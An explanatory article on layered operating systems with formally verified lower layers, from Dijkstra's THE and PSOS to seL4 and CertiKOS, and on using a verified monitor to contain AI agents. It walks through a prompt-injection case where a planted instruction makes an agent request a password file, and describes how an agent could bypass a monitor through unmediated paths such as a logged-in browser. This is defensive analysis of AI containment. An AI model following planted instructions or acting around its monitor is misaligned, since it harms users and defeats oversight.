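# Layered systems with verified lower layers, and their use to contain learned components

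## What does it mean to contain a learned policy in a layered system?

A layered system is a computer system in which each part relies only on the parts beneath it and offers services to the parts above. Edsger Dijkstra's group in Eindhoven built an early operating system, THE, this way in the 1960s. The appeal is still that an engineer can check the lowest part alone, then check the next one up while assuming the lowest works. A few small systems have been checked by mathematical proof. The best known is seL4, a kernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with a proof that its code does what its written specification requires.

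A learned policy is a trained model that chooses actions. It may be a small neural network that picks which way a pilot should turn to avoid another aircraft, or a language model that reads files, sends messages and runs programs for its user. People usually call the second kind an agent. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its choices look good on examples. Nobody writes down rules for those choices, and what the model will do on other inputs stays partly unknown. Containing a learned policy means putting it on top of layers that keep its effects within stated bounds, whatever it chooses.

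### Testing and proof

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers, so it does not show whether the program is correct on other inputs. A proof covers every input. Ordinary code can often be proved correct because a programmer had a reason for each line, and the proof can follow those reasons.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) uses two tiny networks to show why trained models are harder to verify. Each network takes two numbers, x and y, and passes them to three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The network's output is a weighted sum of the three results. In one network, the units compute max(x − y, 0), max(y, 0) and max(−y, 0), and the output is the first plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third always equals y, so the output is max(x − y, 0) +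 y. This proves that the network outputs the larger of x and y for every pair of numbers.

The other network has the same shape but untidy weights such as 0.33 and −0.1. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Its weights show that it cannot find the larger of two negative numbers, although a tester who saw only these results would conclude that it, too, finds the larger number, with a small error. No unit gives less than zero, all three output weights are positive, and the network adds a constant 0.07 at the end, so it never returns less than 0.07, which is what it returns for −5 and −5.

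Bollig shows that, for networks made of such units, an algorithm can always decide whether a requirement written in linear arithmetic holds. Two difficulties remain, and the harder one is stating the requirement. An image classifier should label dogs as dogs, but nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and Bollig notes that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, most often robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer.

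The other difficulty is the computing time that verification takes. One well-studied family of networks gives turn advice to aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs and at most ten written requirements. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original proofs took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Tools have improved a great deal. The winner of the 2026 competition settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and the largest network had 138 million parameters. Yet Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem, and the competition problems show why. Many concern robustness around a single input. One set, for example, tests whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera has moved by about a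 hundredth of a millimetre. In the set nearest to language models, a separate model turns each sentence into a list of thirty numbers, and the tools verify only a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that sorts the lists into two classes.

General-purpose software verifiers fail on much smaller networks, those of 64 to 512 neurons in the tests of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). For specialised tools, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) puts the practical limit near ten million parameters and calls current language models "effectively unverifiable". The competition's largest network exceeds that limit, so the figure is approximate, but language models have billions of parameters and the properties people care about are far broader than robustness. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies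 of language-model agents and found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee that an agent's plan as a whole is safe.

### Proving the code in between

An alternative to verifying the model is to verify the software through which it acts. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) compares this with older fail-safes. A reactor's control rods drop by gravity when active control is lost, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. Neither depends on the rest of the plant working properly.

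Verifying the model itself would require proving that it chooses a safe action for every input. Containing it instead requires proving that the surrounding code produces only permitted effects for every action the model could propose, safe or not. The second proof doesn't involve the model's parameters, so it is no harder for a large model than for a small one. It is also a weaker result, because it limits what the model can bring about but doesn't show that the model does its job well.

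An instruction to the model is not enough to contain it. A developer may write "never read files outside this folder" at the start of an agent's input, but the agent will later read web pages and documents through the same channel, and text in those can override the instruction. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which analyses agents as if they were operating systems, concludes that something outside the model must enforce the rule, however carefully developers word it or train the model to obey it.

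### One stack, from the hardware up

The hardware is the lowest layer. A processor runs programs in either privileged or unprivileged mode, and only privileged programs may execute the instructions that control devices and memory. Memory protection relies on this restriction. The processor uses page tables to translate every address a program uses into a location in physical memory, and only privileged code may change those tables. If a program's page tables have no entry for another program's memory, it cannot read or overwrite that memory.

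The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in privileged mode. It sets up the page tables, shares out processor time and carries messages between the other programs. Its size matters because nothing restrains it. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines to infer that mainstream operating systems, which have tens of millions of lines, contain thousands of faults. The seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines. By the same rule, an unproved kernel of that size would contain about 10 to 36 bugs. That number is small enough to make a proof conceivable, but a proof is still needed because every one of those bugs would be in code with full control of the machine.

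The monitor runs above the kernel, and the learned policy runs above the monitor. The monitor is a small program that checks each action the policy proposes against a rule set (the written rules saying which actions are allowed), then lets it through or refuses it. The monitor and the policy both run in unprivileged mode, and the policy can access files, networks and motors only through the monitor.

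Real deployments are more complicated. In the stack that Moon and Varshney describe, a sandbox, which confines a whole program, sits between the kernel and the layer that acts as the monitor. They formally verified only the monitor layer; engineers audit the sandbox, the kernel and the hardware in the usual way. Large language models also often run on their providers' computers. *Kairos* (2026), a design for checking the effects of agents, treats the connection to the provider as internal to the confined part and must assume that the provider does not collude with an attacker.

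Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the documents in a folder named "reports", and one document contains a planted instruction to fetch the user's password file. The model follows the instruction and produces text requesting that file. A parser turns the text into a structured action with a type (read) and an argument (the file's location). The agent's program cannot open the file itself because the kernel has not given it access to the disk, so it sends the action through a message channel to the monitor. The rule set allows reads only inside "reports", so the monitor refuses the action and the file is never read. The refusal becomes part of the model's next input.

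If the action had named a document in the folder, the monitor would have made a system call, the instruction by which an unprivileged program passes a request to the kernel. In a system call, the processor switches to privileged mode and jumps to an address that the kernel fixed beforehand, so the caller cannot choose which privileged code runs. The kernel checks that the monitor is allowed to read the file, fetches the data from the disk and places it in memory that the monitor can read. The processor then returns to unprivileged mode, and the monitor passes the contents to the model. The monitor must check each action before it takes effect, because a later check could not recall a message already sent. In the set-up of *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), for example, a monitor examines each tool call before the tool runs. With a learned controller, the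 proposed action is a number, such as a rudder angle, and the monitor likewise checks it before it takes effect.

Each layer uses the one below it through an interface, the set of requests that the lower layer accepts. A specification states precisely what the layer must do in answer to each request. Proving a layer correct means proving that its code meets the specification for all requests in any order. The proof cannot show that the specification was the right one. If the rule set had named the wrong folder, a layer proved correct would still have protected the wrong folder. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) notes that proof checkers, the programs that examine a proof step by step, do not catch mistakes in the specification. Heiser explains that people's expectations of a system are informal, and nobody can prove a formal statement equal to an informal one.

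The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. In *Kairos* it consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer. The agent is outside it, and the design allows for a fully hostile agent. The purpose of the arrangement is to keep the learned policy out of the trusted base.

Writers differ on whether the trusted computing base includes parts that have been proved correct. Heiser excludes seL4 because its correctness no longer has to be taken on trust, but he includes the hardware and the assumptions of the proof. The kernel must still work, but the proof is now the reason to believe that it does. A proof also adds components to the base. Moon and Varshney wrote theirs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, so their list includes the Dafny verifier and compiler, along with the rule set and the short piece of code that hands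 over the model's actions.

### Correct layers and unavoidable layers

Containment depends on whether each lower layer meets its specification and whether every effect must pass through the monitor. The second condition, called complete mediation, is one of three classic requirements on a monitor. The other two are that it resist tampering and be small enough to check.

An agent that pays invoices might have a rule that no payment may exceed 200 euros, enforced by a monitor. In one company, the monitor has been proven to apply the rule correctly, but the agent can also use a web browser in which an employee has left the bank's site logged in. The agent pays 1,000 euros there, and the monitor never receives the payment. In another company, only the monitor holds the key to the bank account, so every payment must go through it. But its programmer compared the amounts as text instead of as numbers,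 and "1000" comes before "200" in alphabetical order, so the monitor allows a payment of 1,000 euros. Tests with 150, 300 and 900 euros would not have revealed this error, but an attempt to prove the monitor correct would have failed.

The two companies need different remedies and different evidence. Correctness depends on the code and its specification, and a proof can establish it. Complete mediation depends largely on how someone has set up the system, including which accounts exist, who holds the keys, and what else the agent's program can reach. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed profile for authorising high-risk actions by AI systems, defines how a checker must decide but acknowledges that it only assumes each deployment has no other path to the effect. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) also makes mediation depend on isolating the agent so that it has no other way to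 act.

The kernel and the hardware enforce isolation, so an error in the kernel can make it possible to bypass a monitor that has no errors of its own. Moon and Varshney point to Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that could let a program gain privileges it should not have had. The flaw had been in the kernel for nearly a decade before anyone disclosed it.

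## Why does building in layers make a system easier to check?

A kernel is hard to check because its behavior depends on timing. When a disk finishes a transfer, a clock ticks or someone presses a key, the hardware sends the processor an interrupt, a signal to leave the current program, deal with the event and return. An interrupt can arrive between any two instructions. A mistake may cause a failure only when two events happen in a particular order, so a programmer who runs the same program again may never see the failure.

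Dijkstra recalls in *My recollections of operating system design* that this alarmed him around 1957, when two hardware designers wanted to add interrupts to a new computer, the X1. He delayed the decision for three months. He then tried to prove that a program could always continue correctly after an interrupt, but found that on the proposed hardware it sometimes could not, so the designers changed the hardware.

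Dijkstra (1968), in *The Structure of the "THE"-Multiprogramming System*, says that his group of six people, working about half-time, tried to keep timing errors out of THE from the start because they doubted that they could track them down afterwards.

### The levels of THE

THE ran on a Dutch computer with one processor, a fast memory of about 32,000 words and a slower magnetic drum that held 512,000. It handled a stream of programs for the university, several at a time. The group wrote it as a set of processes, each a single series of steps. Every user program had its own process, as did every tape reader, printer and other device.

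Level 0 shares the processor among the processes. It handles the clock interrupt, which prevents any process from monopolizing the processor. Above this level, each process runs as if it had its own processor, and its code does not depend on how many processors the machine has.

Level 1, the segment controller, moves information between the fast memory and the drum. When a program at a higher level refers to a segment, a named piece of information, the controller finds the page of memory or drum that holds it, so the higher levels never deal with pages.

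Level 2, the message interpreter, shares the operator's keyboard and printer among the processes above it. When the operator starts a conversation, this level must read the opening sentence to find out which process it is for. Each process above level 2 appears to have a private console, but only one conversation can take place at a time.

The message interpreter had to sit above the segment controller (level 1) because memory was scarce and the message vocabulary might grow large. There, the interpreter could keep the vocabulary in segments, which could move to the drum when they weren't in use. At any lower level, the vocabulary would have occupied fast memory permanently.

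Level 3 stores incoming data until a program needs it and outgoing data until a device is ready. It hides the particular readers, punches and printers, so programs above it work with general input and output streams. Its processes sit above the message interpreter because they must be able to send the operator a message when a device breaks down. The users' programs are at level 4, and the human operator is at level 5.

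In *Complexity controlled by hierarchical ordering of function and variability*, Dijkstra describes a layered system as a series of machines. The hardware is the first machine, the lowest layer of software turns it into a more convenient second machine, and the next layer is a program for that second machine. Each layer also uses up resources, such as memory, that then no longer exist for the layers above.

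### Reasoning first, then tests

Before testing anything, the group argued on paper that the processes would cooperate correctly. They required, for example, that no process use information before another had produced it, and that no device receive two tasks at once. They assumed nothing about how fast any process ran. If one process had to wait for another, its code contained an explicit instruction to wait, so the group had to reason only about the order of steps.

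Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* gives a small example of this reasoning. Two processes count events in a shared number. For each event, a process reads the number, adds one and writes the result back. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and the count loses an event. So only one process at a time may be inside this code, which Dijkstra calls a critical section.

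To enforce this, the processes share a second number, s, called a semaphore. It starts at 1 and can never fall below 0. A process subtracts 1 from s before it enters the critical section and adds 1 when it leaves. If s is 0, a process that wants to enter has to wait. Let c be the number of processes inside the critical section. At the start, s + c = 1. Entering lowers s by 1 and raises c by 1, and leaving does the reverse, so s + c always equals 1. Since s is never negative, c is never more than 1. This holds for any number of processes, at any speeds, in any order.

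The group then tested the system level by level, starting with level 0 on the bare machine. They added the next level, or part of it, only after testing the previous one thoroughly. Test programs ran on top of whatever existed so far, and had to force the system into every relevant state and check that it still behaved as specified. The level 0 tests checked that processes received processor time according to the rules, and the level 1 tests made different combinations of demands for memory. One tester had forgotten the clock existed by then, because clock interrupts mattered so little at that level.

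Testing revealed only trivial coding errors, about one per 500 instructions, and the group found each within ten minutes. Dijkstra reported this before testing was complete, but he still wrote that the finished system was guaranteed to be flawless.

The evidence that the THE system was correct comes from careful argument and systematic testing, without a machine-checked proof, so it does not support a guarantee. People wrote and checked the arguments, and no tool connected them to the code, which the group wrote in machine instructions. Dijkstra admits that he calls this kind of reasoning a correctness proof without having formalised what a valid one requires, and in one of his examples he has to repair an argument that left out a case. Choosing the relevant states also took judgement. He calls it a major intellectual effort and says the group succeeded as far as they knew.

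### Counting the states

Nobody can test a general-purpose computer on every program it might run. A tester has to pick the cases that matter, and Dijkstra argues that a tester can't do this without knowing how the system works inside. He claims that layers keep the number of relevant cases small enough to test them all. If one piece of code had handled both the clock and the drum, he writes, there would have been too many relevant states to test exhaustively.

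Suppose a system has five levels, each with 20 possible states. If the behaviour of every level can depend on the states of all the others, the tester must check 20⁵ = 3,200,000 combinations, which takes 37 days at one test per second. If each level hides its state from the others, the tester can check one level at a time, starting with the lowest, and finish after 100 tests, in less than two minutes. Adding a sixth level would multiply the number of tests by 20 in the first case but add only 20 tests in the second.

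The saving depends on each level completely hiding its state from the levels above. Whatever state it is in, a lower level must behave towards those levels exactly as its interface specifies, and they must be able to reach it or be affected by it only through that interface. This second requirement resembles complete mediation. If two of the five levels fail these requirements and can affect each other directly, they have 400 combined states, and the total rises from 100 to 460. If all five fail, the total returns to 3.2 million.

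Such failures can be hard to notice because a level can depend on a lower one without calling it. Level 0 of THE hides the clock only because nothing above it relies on how fast a process runs. If a programmer had written a process that worked only if another finished within a second, the first process's correctness would have depended on how level 0 happened to share the processor, and testing either level alone would have missed the problem.

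Critical sections also reduce the number of cases to check among the processes within a system. Dijkstra points out that without them, a proof would have to consider every group of processes that might be halfway through an update at the same time. The number of groups grows like 2 to the power N for N processes, so ten processes give about a thousand.

### What makes one part lower than another

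Calling a system layered conveys little unless the writer specifies what puts one part below another. Parnas (1974) points out in *On a 'Buzzword'* that any system is a hierarchy if one counts it as a single part on a single level. A relation between parts produces levels whenever it contains no loops, and he found that writers on operating systems had several such relations in mind. For example, one process may give work to another or allocate memory to it, and one program may have access to another's data or be part of a larger module.

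Ordering a system's parts by privilege can give a different result from ordering them by dependence. Multics, a large operating system, arranged its programs in rings, with the most sensitive in the innermost ring. Inner programs could freely access the outer rings, while the system tightly controlled access in the other direction. But inner programs also called outer ones to get their work done. An engineer could not have checked the inner rings first and left the outer ones for later, because the inner rings depended on less protected code.

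The relation that matters for checking is the one Parnas (1979) calls "uses". Program A uses program B if A may need a correctly working B to meet its own specification. If no program uses one at a higher level, an engineer can check each level before the levels above it exist.

Using a program is different from calling it. Parnas gives the example of a routine that must find the next odd number in a sequence, or call another routine, DONE, if there is none. The routine calls DONE but does not use it, because once it has made the call it has met its specification, whatever DONE does next.

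The same distinction applies to a monitor that constrains a learned policy. The monitor sends its refusals back to the policy, but it does not use the policy, because it works correctly even if the policy ignores the refusals or responds badly. If the monitor relied on a language model to judge whether an action was safe, it would use that model, and the model would become part of the trusted base.

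A containing layer also needs protection from the layers above it. *Reflections on an Operating System Design* (Lampson and Sturgis, 1976) describes an operating system built at Berkeley for the CDC 6400 computer, in which each layer built on the facilities of earlier layers and protected itself from malfunctions in later ones.

### The Provably Secure Operating System

People from the software industry told Dijkstra that his methods might not work outside a university or on a bigger project. He replied that a larger project needs structure even more. The Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, was an attempt to apply layers on a much larger scale. A group at SRI, a research institute in California, designed it between 1973 and 1980. They wanted a general-purpose system whose security could be proved formally.

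An early report, *A Provably Secure Operating System* (Neumann, Robinson and colleagues, 1975), specified 11 levels. *The foundations of a provably secure operating system (PSOS)* (Feiertag and Neumann, 1979) described 17, numbered 0 to 16 and divided into about 20 modules. Level 0 manages capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that a program must present to use any object. Levels 1 to 5 cover the physical machine, including its registers, interrupts and clocks. Levels 6 to 8 provide system processes, pages and segments. Directories and user processes are at higher levels, and the top level interprets users' requests.

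The group called its approach the Hierarchical Development Methodology. The designers specified every module in a formal language called SPECIAL, stating what each function does and when it reports an error. They then described how each level is built on the ones below. A mapping function defines how the lower levels represent the information at a higher level. In the 1975 design, for instance, a directory is a list of names and capabilities stored in a segment, and the mapping function defines which contents of the segment stand for which list. An abstract program describes how each higher function works by calling lower ones.

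These descriptions divide the proof into two tasks, showing that the specifications satisfy the security requirements and showing that the programs satisfy the specifications. For example, the argument that nobody can forge a capability is short at the level of the design. Only two machine instructions create capabilities, neither can add rights to an existing one, and the hardware prevents programs from accessing the bit that marks a capability. Proving that a particular processor behaves this way would require reasoning about its circuits.

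The PSOS group proved very little, although the name stands for Provably Secure Operating System. In their 2003 retrospective, *PSOS Revisited*, Neumann and Feiertag report only some simple illustrative proofs and say that it would be incorrect to call PSOS a proven secure system. The group did write extensive specifications, which covered the modules at each level, the connections between levels, and several example applications.

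PSOS also remained a design. In 1979, no single commercial computer had all the features needed to run it efficiently, although each feature existed on some machine. Ford Aerospace and Honeywell later studied whether they could build it, and those studies led to other systems. Ford Aerospace also used SRI's method to specify KSOS and to analyse how secret information could flow through it. The *KSOS Final Report* (1981) describes KSOS as a provably secure replacement for Unix. Neumann and Feiertag mention no proofs of its code, only an analysis of what such proofs would require. PSOS is good evidence that designers can specify a whole operating system in layers, but it leaves open whether anyone could have proved the code correct or made the system run well.

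The main alternative in the 1970s was to gather the security-critical code into a small kernel and worry less about the rest. Feiertag and Neumann saw the appeal but observed that the existing kernels were still quite large. Two of them also relied on "trusted processes" outside the kernel for jobs such as backing up files and connecting to networks. An error in one of these processes could break security as easily as an error in the kernel, so keeping them outside the kernel did not reduce the amount of code that had to be trusted.

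By 2003, most of the individual techniques in PSOS had become common, but strict layering had not, except in network protocols. Neumann and Feiertag attribute this to the way people develop software. Strict layers need firm control over the whole design, while most teams keep changing every part of it. Components can also affect each other through dependencies that aren't explicit in the code, so a programmer can break the layering without noticing. Neumann and Feiertag doubted that finding good layers for the networked systems of 2003 would be as easy as it had been for PSOS, but they still thought it was worth the effort. PSOS's hardware capabilities later returned in CHERI, a research processor that Neumann and Watson designed so that existing software could adopt capabilities gradually (*Capabilities Revisited*, 2010).

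### Circular dependencies

A common objection to layering is that the parts of a real system need each other. For example, a scheduler, which decides which task runs next, might keep its records in files, while the file system runs as a set of tasks and so needs the scheduler. Neither can work before the other, so neither can be checked first. Parnas warns that programmers can end up with a system in which "nothing works until everything works" if they freely call whatever seems useful.

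A designer can sometimes remove the loop by giving the scheduler its own simple routines for reading and writing the disk, which duplicates some code, or by splitting one of the services in two. PSOS provides system processes at level 6 and user processes at level 12, with pages and segments in between. The code that manages pages can rely on system processes, and user processes can rely on pages. With only one kind of process, processes and pages would have depended on each other.

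If a loop has to stay, Parnas suggests treating the programs in it as a single part. This preserves the order among the remaining parts but saves less checking. In the earlier example, two levels of 20 states each would become one part with 400 states. A loop through the whole system would leave a single level, so layering would save no checking.

Removing loops is much easier in a new design than in an existing system. Even simplifying an old system enough to inspect it can take years. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) describes three years of work on a simpler version of the central part of Multics, meant to make a security audit feasible.

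Some properties can be proved without strict layers. Lauesen's *A Large Semaphore Based Operating System* presents a system for the RC 4000 computer as an alternative to Dijkstra's hierarchy and proves that it never deadlocks, meaning that its processes can never all end up waiting for each other. But freedom from deadlock is only one property, and proving it establishes far less than proving that each part meets its specification.

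### The cost in speed

Layers could also make a system slow, because delays add up if a request has to pass through 12 layers on its way to the hardware and each does some work. Neumann and Feiertag cite two critics who considered layering generally undesirable for this reason, but reply that layers describe what depends on what, and that a running program need not pass through them one at a time. In their design, once the system has set up a user process and its links to memory, an operation at level 12 can run as a single hardware instruction.

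Parnas similarly argues that the "uses" hierarchy in software matters when people write or change a program. If the lower-level programs are macros, whose text a tool copies into the higher-level programs before they run, the finished system contains no trace of the levels.

These replies show that layers don't have to be slow, though no measurements support the PSOS example because PSOS never ran. The replies also don't apply to a boundary that has to exist while the system is running, such as the one between a learned policy and its monitor. Neumann and Watson note that when separate address spaces keep programs apart, each crossing between them adds significant overhead. A developer could avoid this overhead by copying the monitor into the agent's own program, but any code that the agent managed to run there could alter the monitor.

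## How is one layer proved correct on top of another?

A proof that a layer is correct starts with a link between its specification and its code, such as the mapping functions of PSOS. The rest of the proof shows that running the code never breaks this link. Computer scientists call the result refinement, which means that the code can do only what its specification allows.

### Refinement by forward simulation

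The method compares two machines. The abstract machine follows the specification, and its state contains only what the layer's users need to know. The concrete machine runs the code, and its state is the actual contents of memory. A relation R states which abstract states correspond to which concrete states. Let a stand for an abstract state, c for a concrete state, and → for one step of either machine. The relation has to meet two conditions:

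- The starting states correspond: R(a₀, c₀).
- Every step of the code keeps the correspondence: if R(a, c) and c → c′, then there is an abstract state a′ such that a →* a′ and R(a′, c′).

The symbol →* allows zero or more steps, because code often takes many small steps where the specification takes one. Any result a caller can see, such as a returned number, must also be the same on both machines.

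A relation that meets these conditions is a forward simulation. It covers runs of any length, since the starting states correspond and every step preserves the correspondence. If the abstract machine can never reach a state in which two programs own the same memory, the code can never reach a concrete state that corresponds to such a state.

An endless loop can also meet the conditions, because the abstract machine can match each step of the loop by taking no step. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a function that should compute factorials. If the specification only restricts which answers the function may return, a version that never returns satisfies it. A complete proof therefore also shows that each operation finishes.

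Gu and colleagues prove their simulations in the opposite direction, which they found easier. They start from a step of the specification and show that the code has a matching run. This alone shows only that the code can behave correctly. But their machine is deterministic, meaning its state and inputs determine what it does next, so the matching run is the only possible one.

### A page allocator and the page tables above it

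A kernel divides physical memory into pages, often of 4 kilobytes, and an allocator tracks which pages are free. A simplified version of an allocator that Gu and colleagues verify stores a bitmap b with one bit for each of n pages, where b[i] is 0 if page i is free and 1 if it is in use. The abstract state is the set F of free pages. The relation R holds when, for every page i, i is in F exactly when b[i] = 0. For eight pages, numbered from 0, the bitmap 11010010 corresponds to F = {2, 4, 5, 7}.

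The specification has two operations. *Alloc* removes the smallest page number from F and returns it, or reports failure if F is empty. *Free* takes the number of a page in use and puts it back into F.

The code for *alloc* checks the bits in order, starting with page 0. When it finds a 0, it changes that bit to 1 and returns the page number. The proof uses the fact that whenever the search reaches page i, all the earlier bits are 1. So if b[i] is 0, i is the smallest number in F, and changing that bit to 1 gives the bitmap for F without i, as the specification requires. If the search passes the last page, every bit is 1, so F is empty and reporting failure is correct. The search always ends because n − i, the number of pages left to check, falls by one at each step and cannot go below zero. In the example, *alloc* returns 2, the bitmap becomes 11110010 and F becomes {4, 5, 7}.

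Gu and colleagues split their version of this proof across two layers. The lower layer contains only two functions, one to read a table entry and one to write it, and its proof involves memory addresses (the mark for page i is 8i + 4 bytes from the start of the table). The upper layer contains the search and accesses the table only through those two functions, so the proof of the search doesn't involve addresses.

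The page tables form the next layer. Each process has its own table and owns the pages in it. To *map* an address that has no page yet, the code calls *alloc* and records the returned page in the table. To *unmap* an address, it deletes the entry and calls *free* on the page.

The claim to prove is that no page ever has two owners. It follows from an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every operation preserves. This invariant has two parts:

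1. Each page appears in at most one entry across all the tables.
2. No page that appears in a table is in F.

At the start, all tables are empty, so both parts hold. When *map* calls *alloc*, the specification guarantees that the returned page was in F. By part 2, no table contained it, so the new entry is its only one and part 1 still holds. *Alloc* has also removed the page from F, which preserves part 2. When *unmap* deletes an entry, by part 1 that was the page's only entry, so *free* can return the page to F without breaking part 2. If no other operation changes the tables or F, no page can have two owners.

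This argument relies only on the allocator's specification, so the page-table proof would still hold if a programmer replaced the bitmap with a linked list and proved the list correct against the same specification.

### How a hidden dependence breaks the proof

Suppose another programmer adds a routine that reclaims memory. It finds pages that no program has used recently and clears their bits directly in the bitmap, without deleting their table entries. If process A owns page 2 but hasn't used it recently, the routine sets b[2] to 0. The bitmap still represents a set of free pages, but the set now includes a page that A still owns. The next call to *alloc* returns page 2, and *map* gives it to process B. A and B can now read and overwrite each other's data, although *alloc*, *free*, *map* and *unmap* all still meet their specifications.

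The proof fails at the step that assumes no other operation changes F. Gu and colleagues prevent this by giving each interface a single abstract state and removing the higher layers' permission to access the memory that represents it. Under this rule, the programmer could build the reclaiming routine above the page tables, where it would have to call *unmap*, or below them, which would require changing the interface and the proofs that rely on it.

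A layer can also depend on behaviour that the specification doesn't guarantee. Suppose the page-table code builds a large page by calling *alloc* twice, which works only if the two pages are adjacent. On a freshly started machine they are, and tests would probably pass. With F = {2, 4, 5, 7}, the calls return 2 and 4. Anyone trying to prove the code correct would find the problem, because the specification doesn't imply that successive calls return adjacent pages.

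### Proving the result for every program above

The four operations are useful only if other programs can rely on them. Let M be the code of a layer, L₁ the interface beneath it and L₂ the interface it provides. Write P ⊕ M for a program P combined with M, and ⊑ for "refines". Contextual refinement is the statement that, for every program P,

(P ⊕ M) on L₁ ⊑ P on L₂.

The left side describes P running with the real code, and the right side describes it running on an imaginary machine that has the operations of L₂ built in. The statement means that anything P does on the real system could also happen on the imaginary one. Gu, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, point out that if this fails for some program, running that program can reveal that the kernel violates its specification.

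Containment needs a theorem about every program. If the theorem covered only well-behaved programs, someone would first have to verify the learned policy.

Contextual refinement also lets proofs of separate layers combine. Suppose M is a kernel, and N is a monitor that runs on L₂ and provides L₃, an interface whose only effects are those that the rule set allows. Let Q be the agent's program. Then

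(Q ⊕ N ⊕ M) on L₁ ⊑ (Q ⊕ N) on L₂ ⊑ Q on L₃.

The proof first applies the kernel's theorem to the monitor and the agent together, then applies the monitor's theorem to the agent alone. So whatever the agent does on the real system, it could also have done on a machine where forbidden effects do not exist. In Moon and Varshney's stack, the first step depends on ordinary auditing.

The theorem covers a program P only if P never gets stuck on L₂, meaning that P never reaches a point where the specification defines no next step. This condition is acceptable inside a kernel. For example, in the allocator that Gu and colleagues verify, the function that writes a table entry has a specified result only for page numbers below 1,048,576, and the proof shows that its callers stay within that range. Nobody can show the same for a learned policy, so the interface it uses must define an outcome for every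 request, even a senseless one, such as returning an error and changing nothing.

The agent's program must also have no way to reach the kernel's memory except through the interface. For unprivileged programs, the page tables guarantee this. Gu and colleagues built a kernel that runs some programs in privileged mode, which cut the processor cycles needed for a system call by a factor of ten to a hundred. They intended this only for programs that someone can certify as safe, so a program that runs whatever code a learned policy writes would not qualify.

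### CertiKOS

Researchers at Yale University used this method to build a family of kernels called CertiKOS. They wrote the proofs in Coq, a proof assistant (a program that helps people construct a formal proof and checks every step). The most realistic of the four kernels in the 2015 paper by Gu and colleagues has about 3,000 lines of C and assembly code in 37 layers. It is also a hypervisor, meaning it can run a whole operating system as a guest, in this case Linux.

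That is about 80 lines per layer. The team made the layers thin because it is hard to prove that code matches a specification that differs greatly from it. For example, the kernel keeps waiting threads (separate sequences of instructions) in a queue, which the C code stores as records that point to the previous and next record. The team first proved that the code matches a specification that represents these pointers as positions in a table, then proved that this specification matches a simple list. Similarly, a function that handles memory faults depends on a function more than 20 layers below, and the team considered a direct proof across those layers infeasible.

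Thin layers also made the kernel easier to change. The team removed the top 12 layers to produce a version for small embedded devices. The functions now at the top needed no new specifications, and the work took half a person-month. By contrast, in Vaynberg and Shao's earlier proof of a small memory manager, lower layers could call higher ones. Gu and colleagues report that this made the manager's start-up function much harder to verify, which supports Parnas's warning about loops.

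The 2015 paper reports that the 37-layer kernel took less than one person-year, but its breakdown adds up to 13 person-months: 9.5 for planning and developing the basic kernel, 2 for linking and producing the code, and 1.5 for adding the hypervisor. The later paper gives two person-years for the single-processor kernel, which seems to include later additions. Both figures are far below the 11 person-years for seL4. Gu and colleagues suggest that seL4 took longer partly because its specifications had no layers. The comparison can't establish that, since seL4 came first, is larger, and offers different features.

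The theorem covers the system calls, the interrupt handlers and most of the start-up process, on a machine with one processor. It leaves out the device drivers and 470 lines of other code, including the first start-up steps, the program loader and a function that copies memory.

### Several processors at once

The team's next kernel, mC2, first described in 2016, has 6,500 lines of code and runs on several processors at once. Using several processors makes refinement harder to prove because another processor may change shared memory between any two instructions.

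Gu and colleagues deal with this by recording every action visible to other processors as an event in a log. They then verify the code for one processor at a time, assuming only that the events added by other processors satisfy certain conditions, for example that a processor holding a lock releases it within a fixed number of steps. Finally, they prove that each processor's code satisfies the conditions assumed in the proofs for the others, so the separate proofs combine into one about the whole machine.

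The team found an error in a lock when they could not prove that it met its specification. The lock protects a critical section of the kind Dijkstra described. A processor that wants the lock takes a numbered ticket and waits until a counter reaches that number. The first version of the code made a processor wait as long as the counter was less than its ticket number, and it passed all the team's tests. But ticket numbers have 32 bits, so after 4,294,967,295 they start again at 0. The counter is never less than 0, so a processor with ticket 0 would enter the critical section immediately, even if another processor was still inside. The team also found that a queue from a popular operating-systems textbook could leave a waiting thread asleep forever.

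The completed proof shows that every system call follows its specification and eventually returns. It also rules out buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Processes in mC2 can share pages, so the kernel keeps a set of owners for each page instead of limiting each page to one owner. It can free a page only when one owner is left.

The proof assumes that changes to memory appear in the same order to all processors, which x86 does not fully guarantee. Gu and colleagues believe the result still holds on x86, but they have not proved it. The kernel also has no verified file storage.

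### Letting a solver find the proof

Writing proofs in Coq takes a lot of expert work. The new concurrent features of mC2 alone needed about 50,000 lines of proof scripts. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, can automate much of this work. A verifier can use it to look for a kernel state and a request on which the code and the specification disagree. If the solver shows that there are none, the code meets the specification for every state and request that the formula covers. If it finds one, the programmer has a concrete example of the error.

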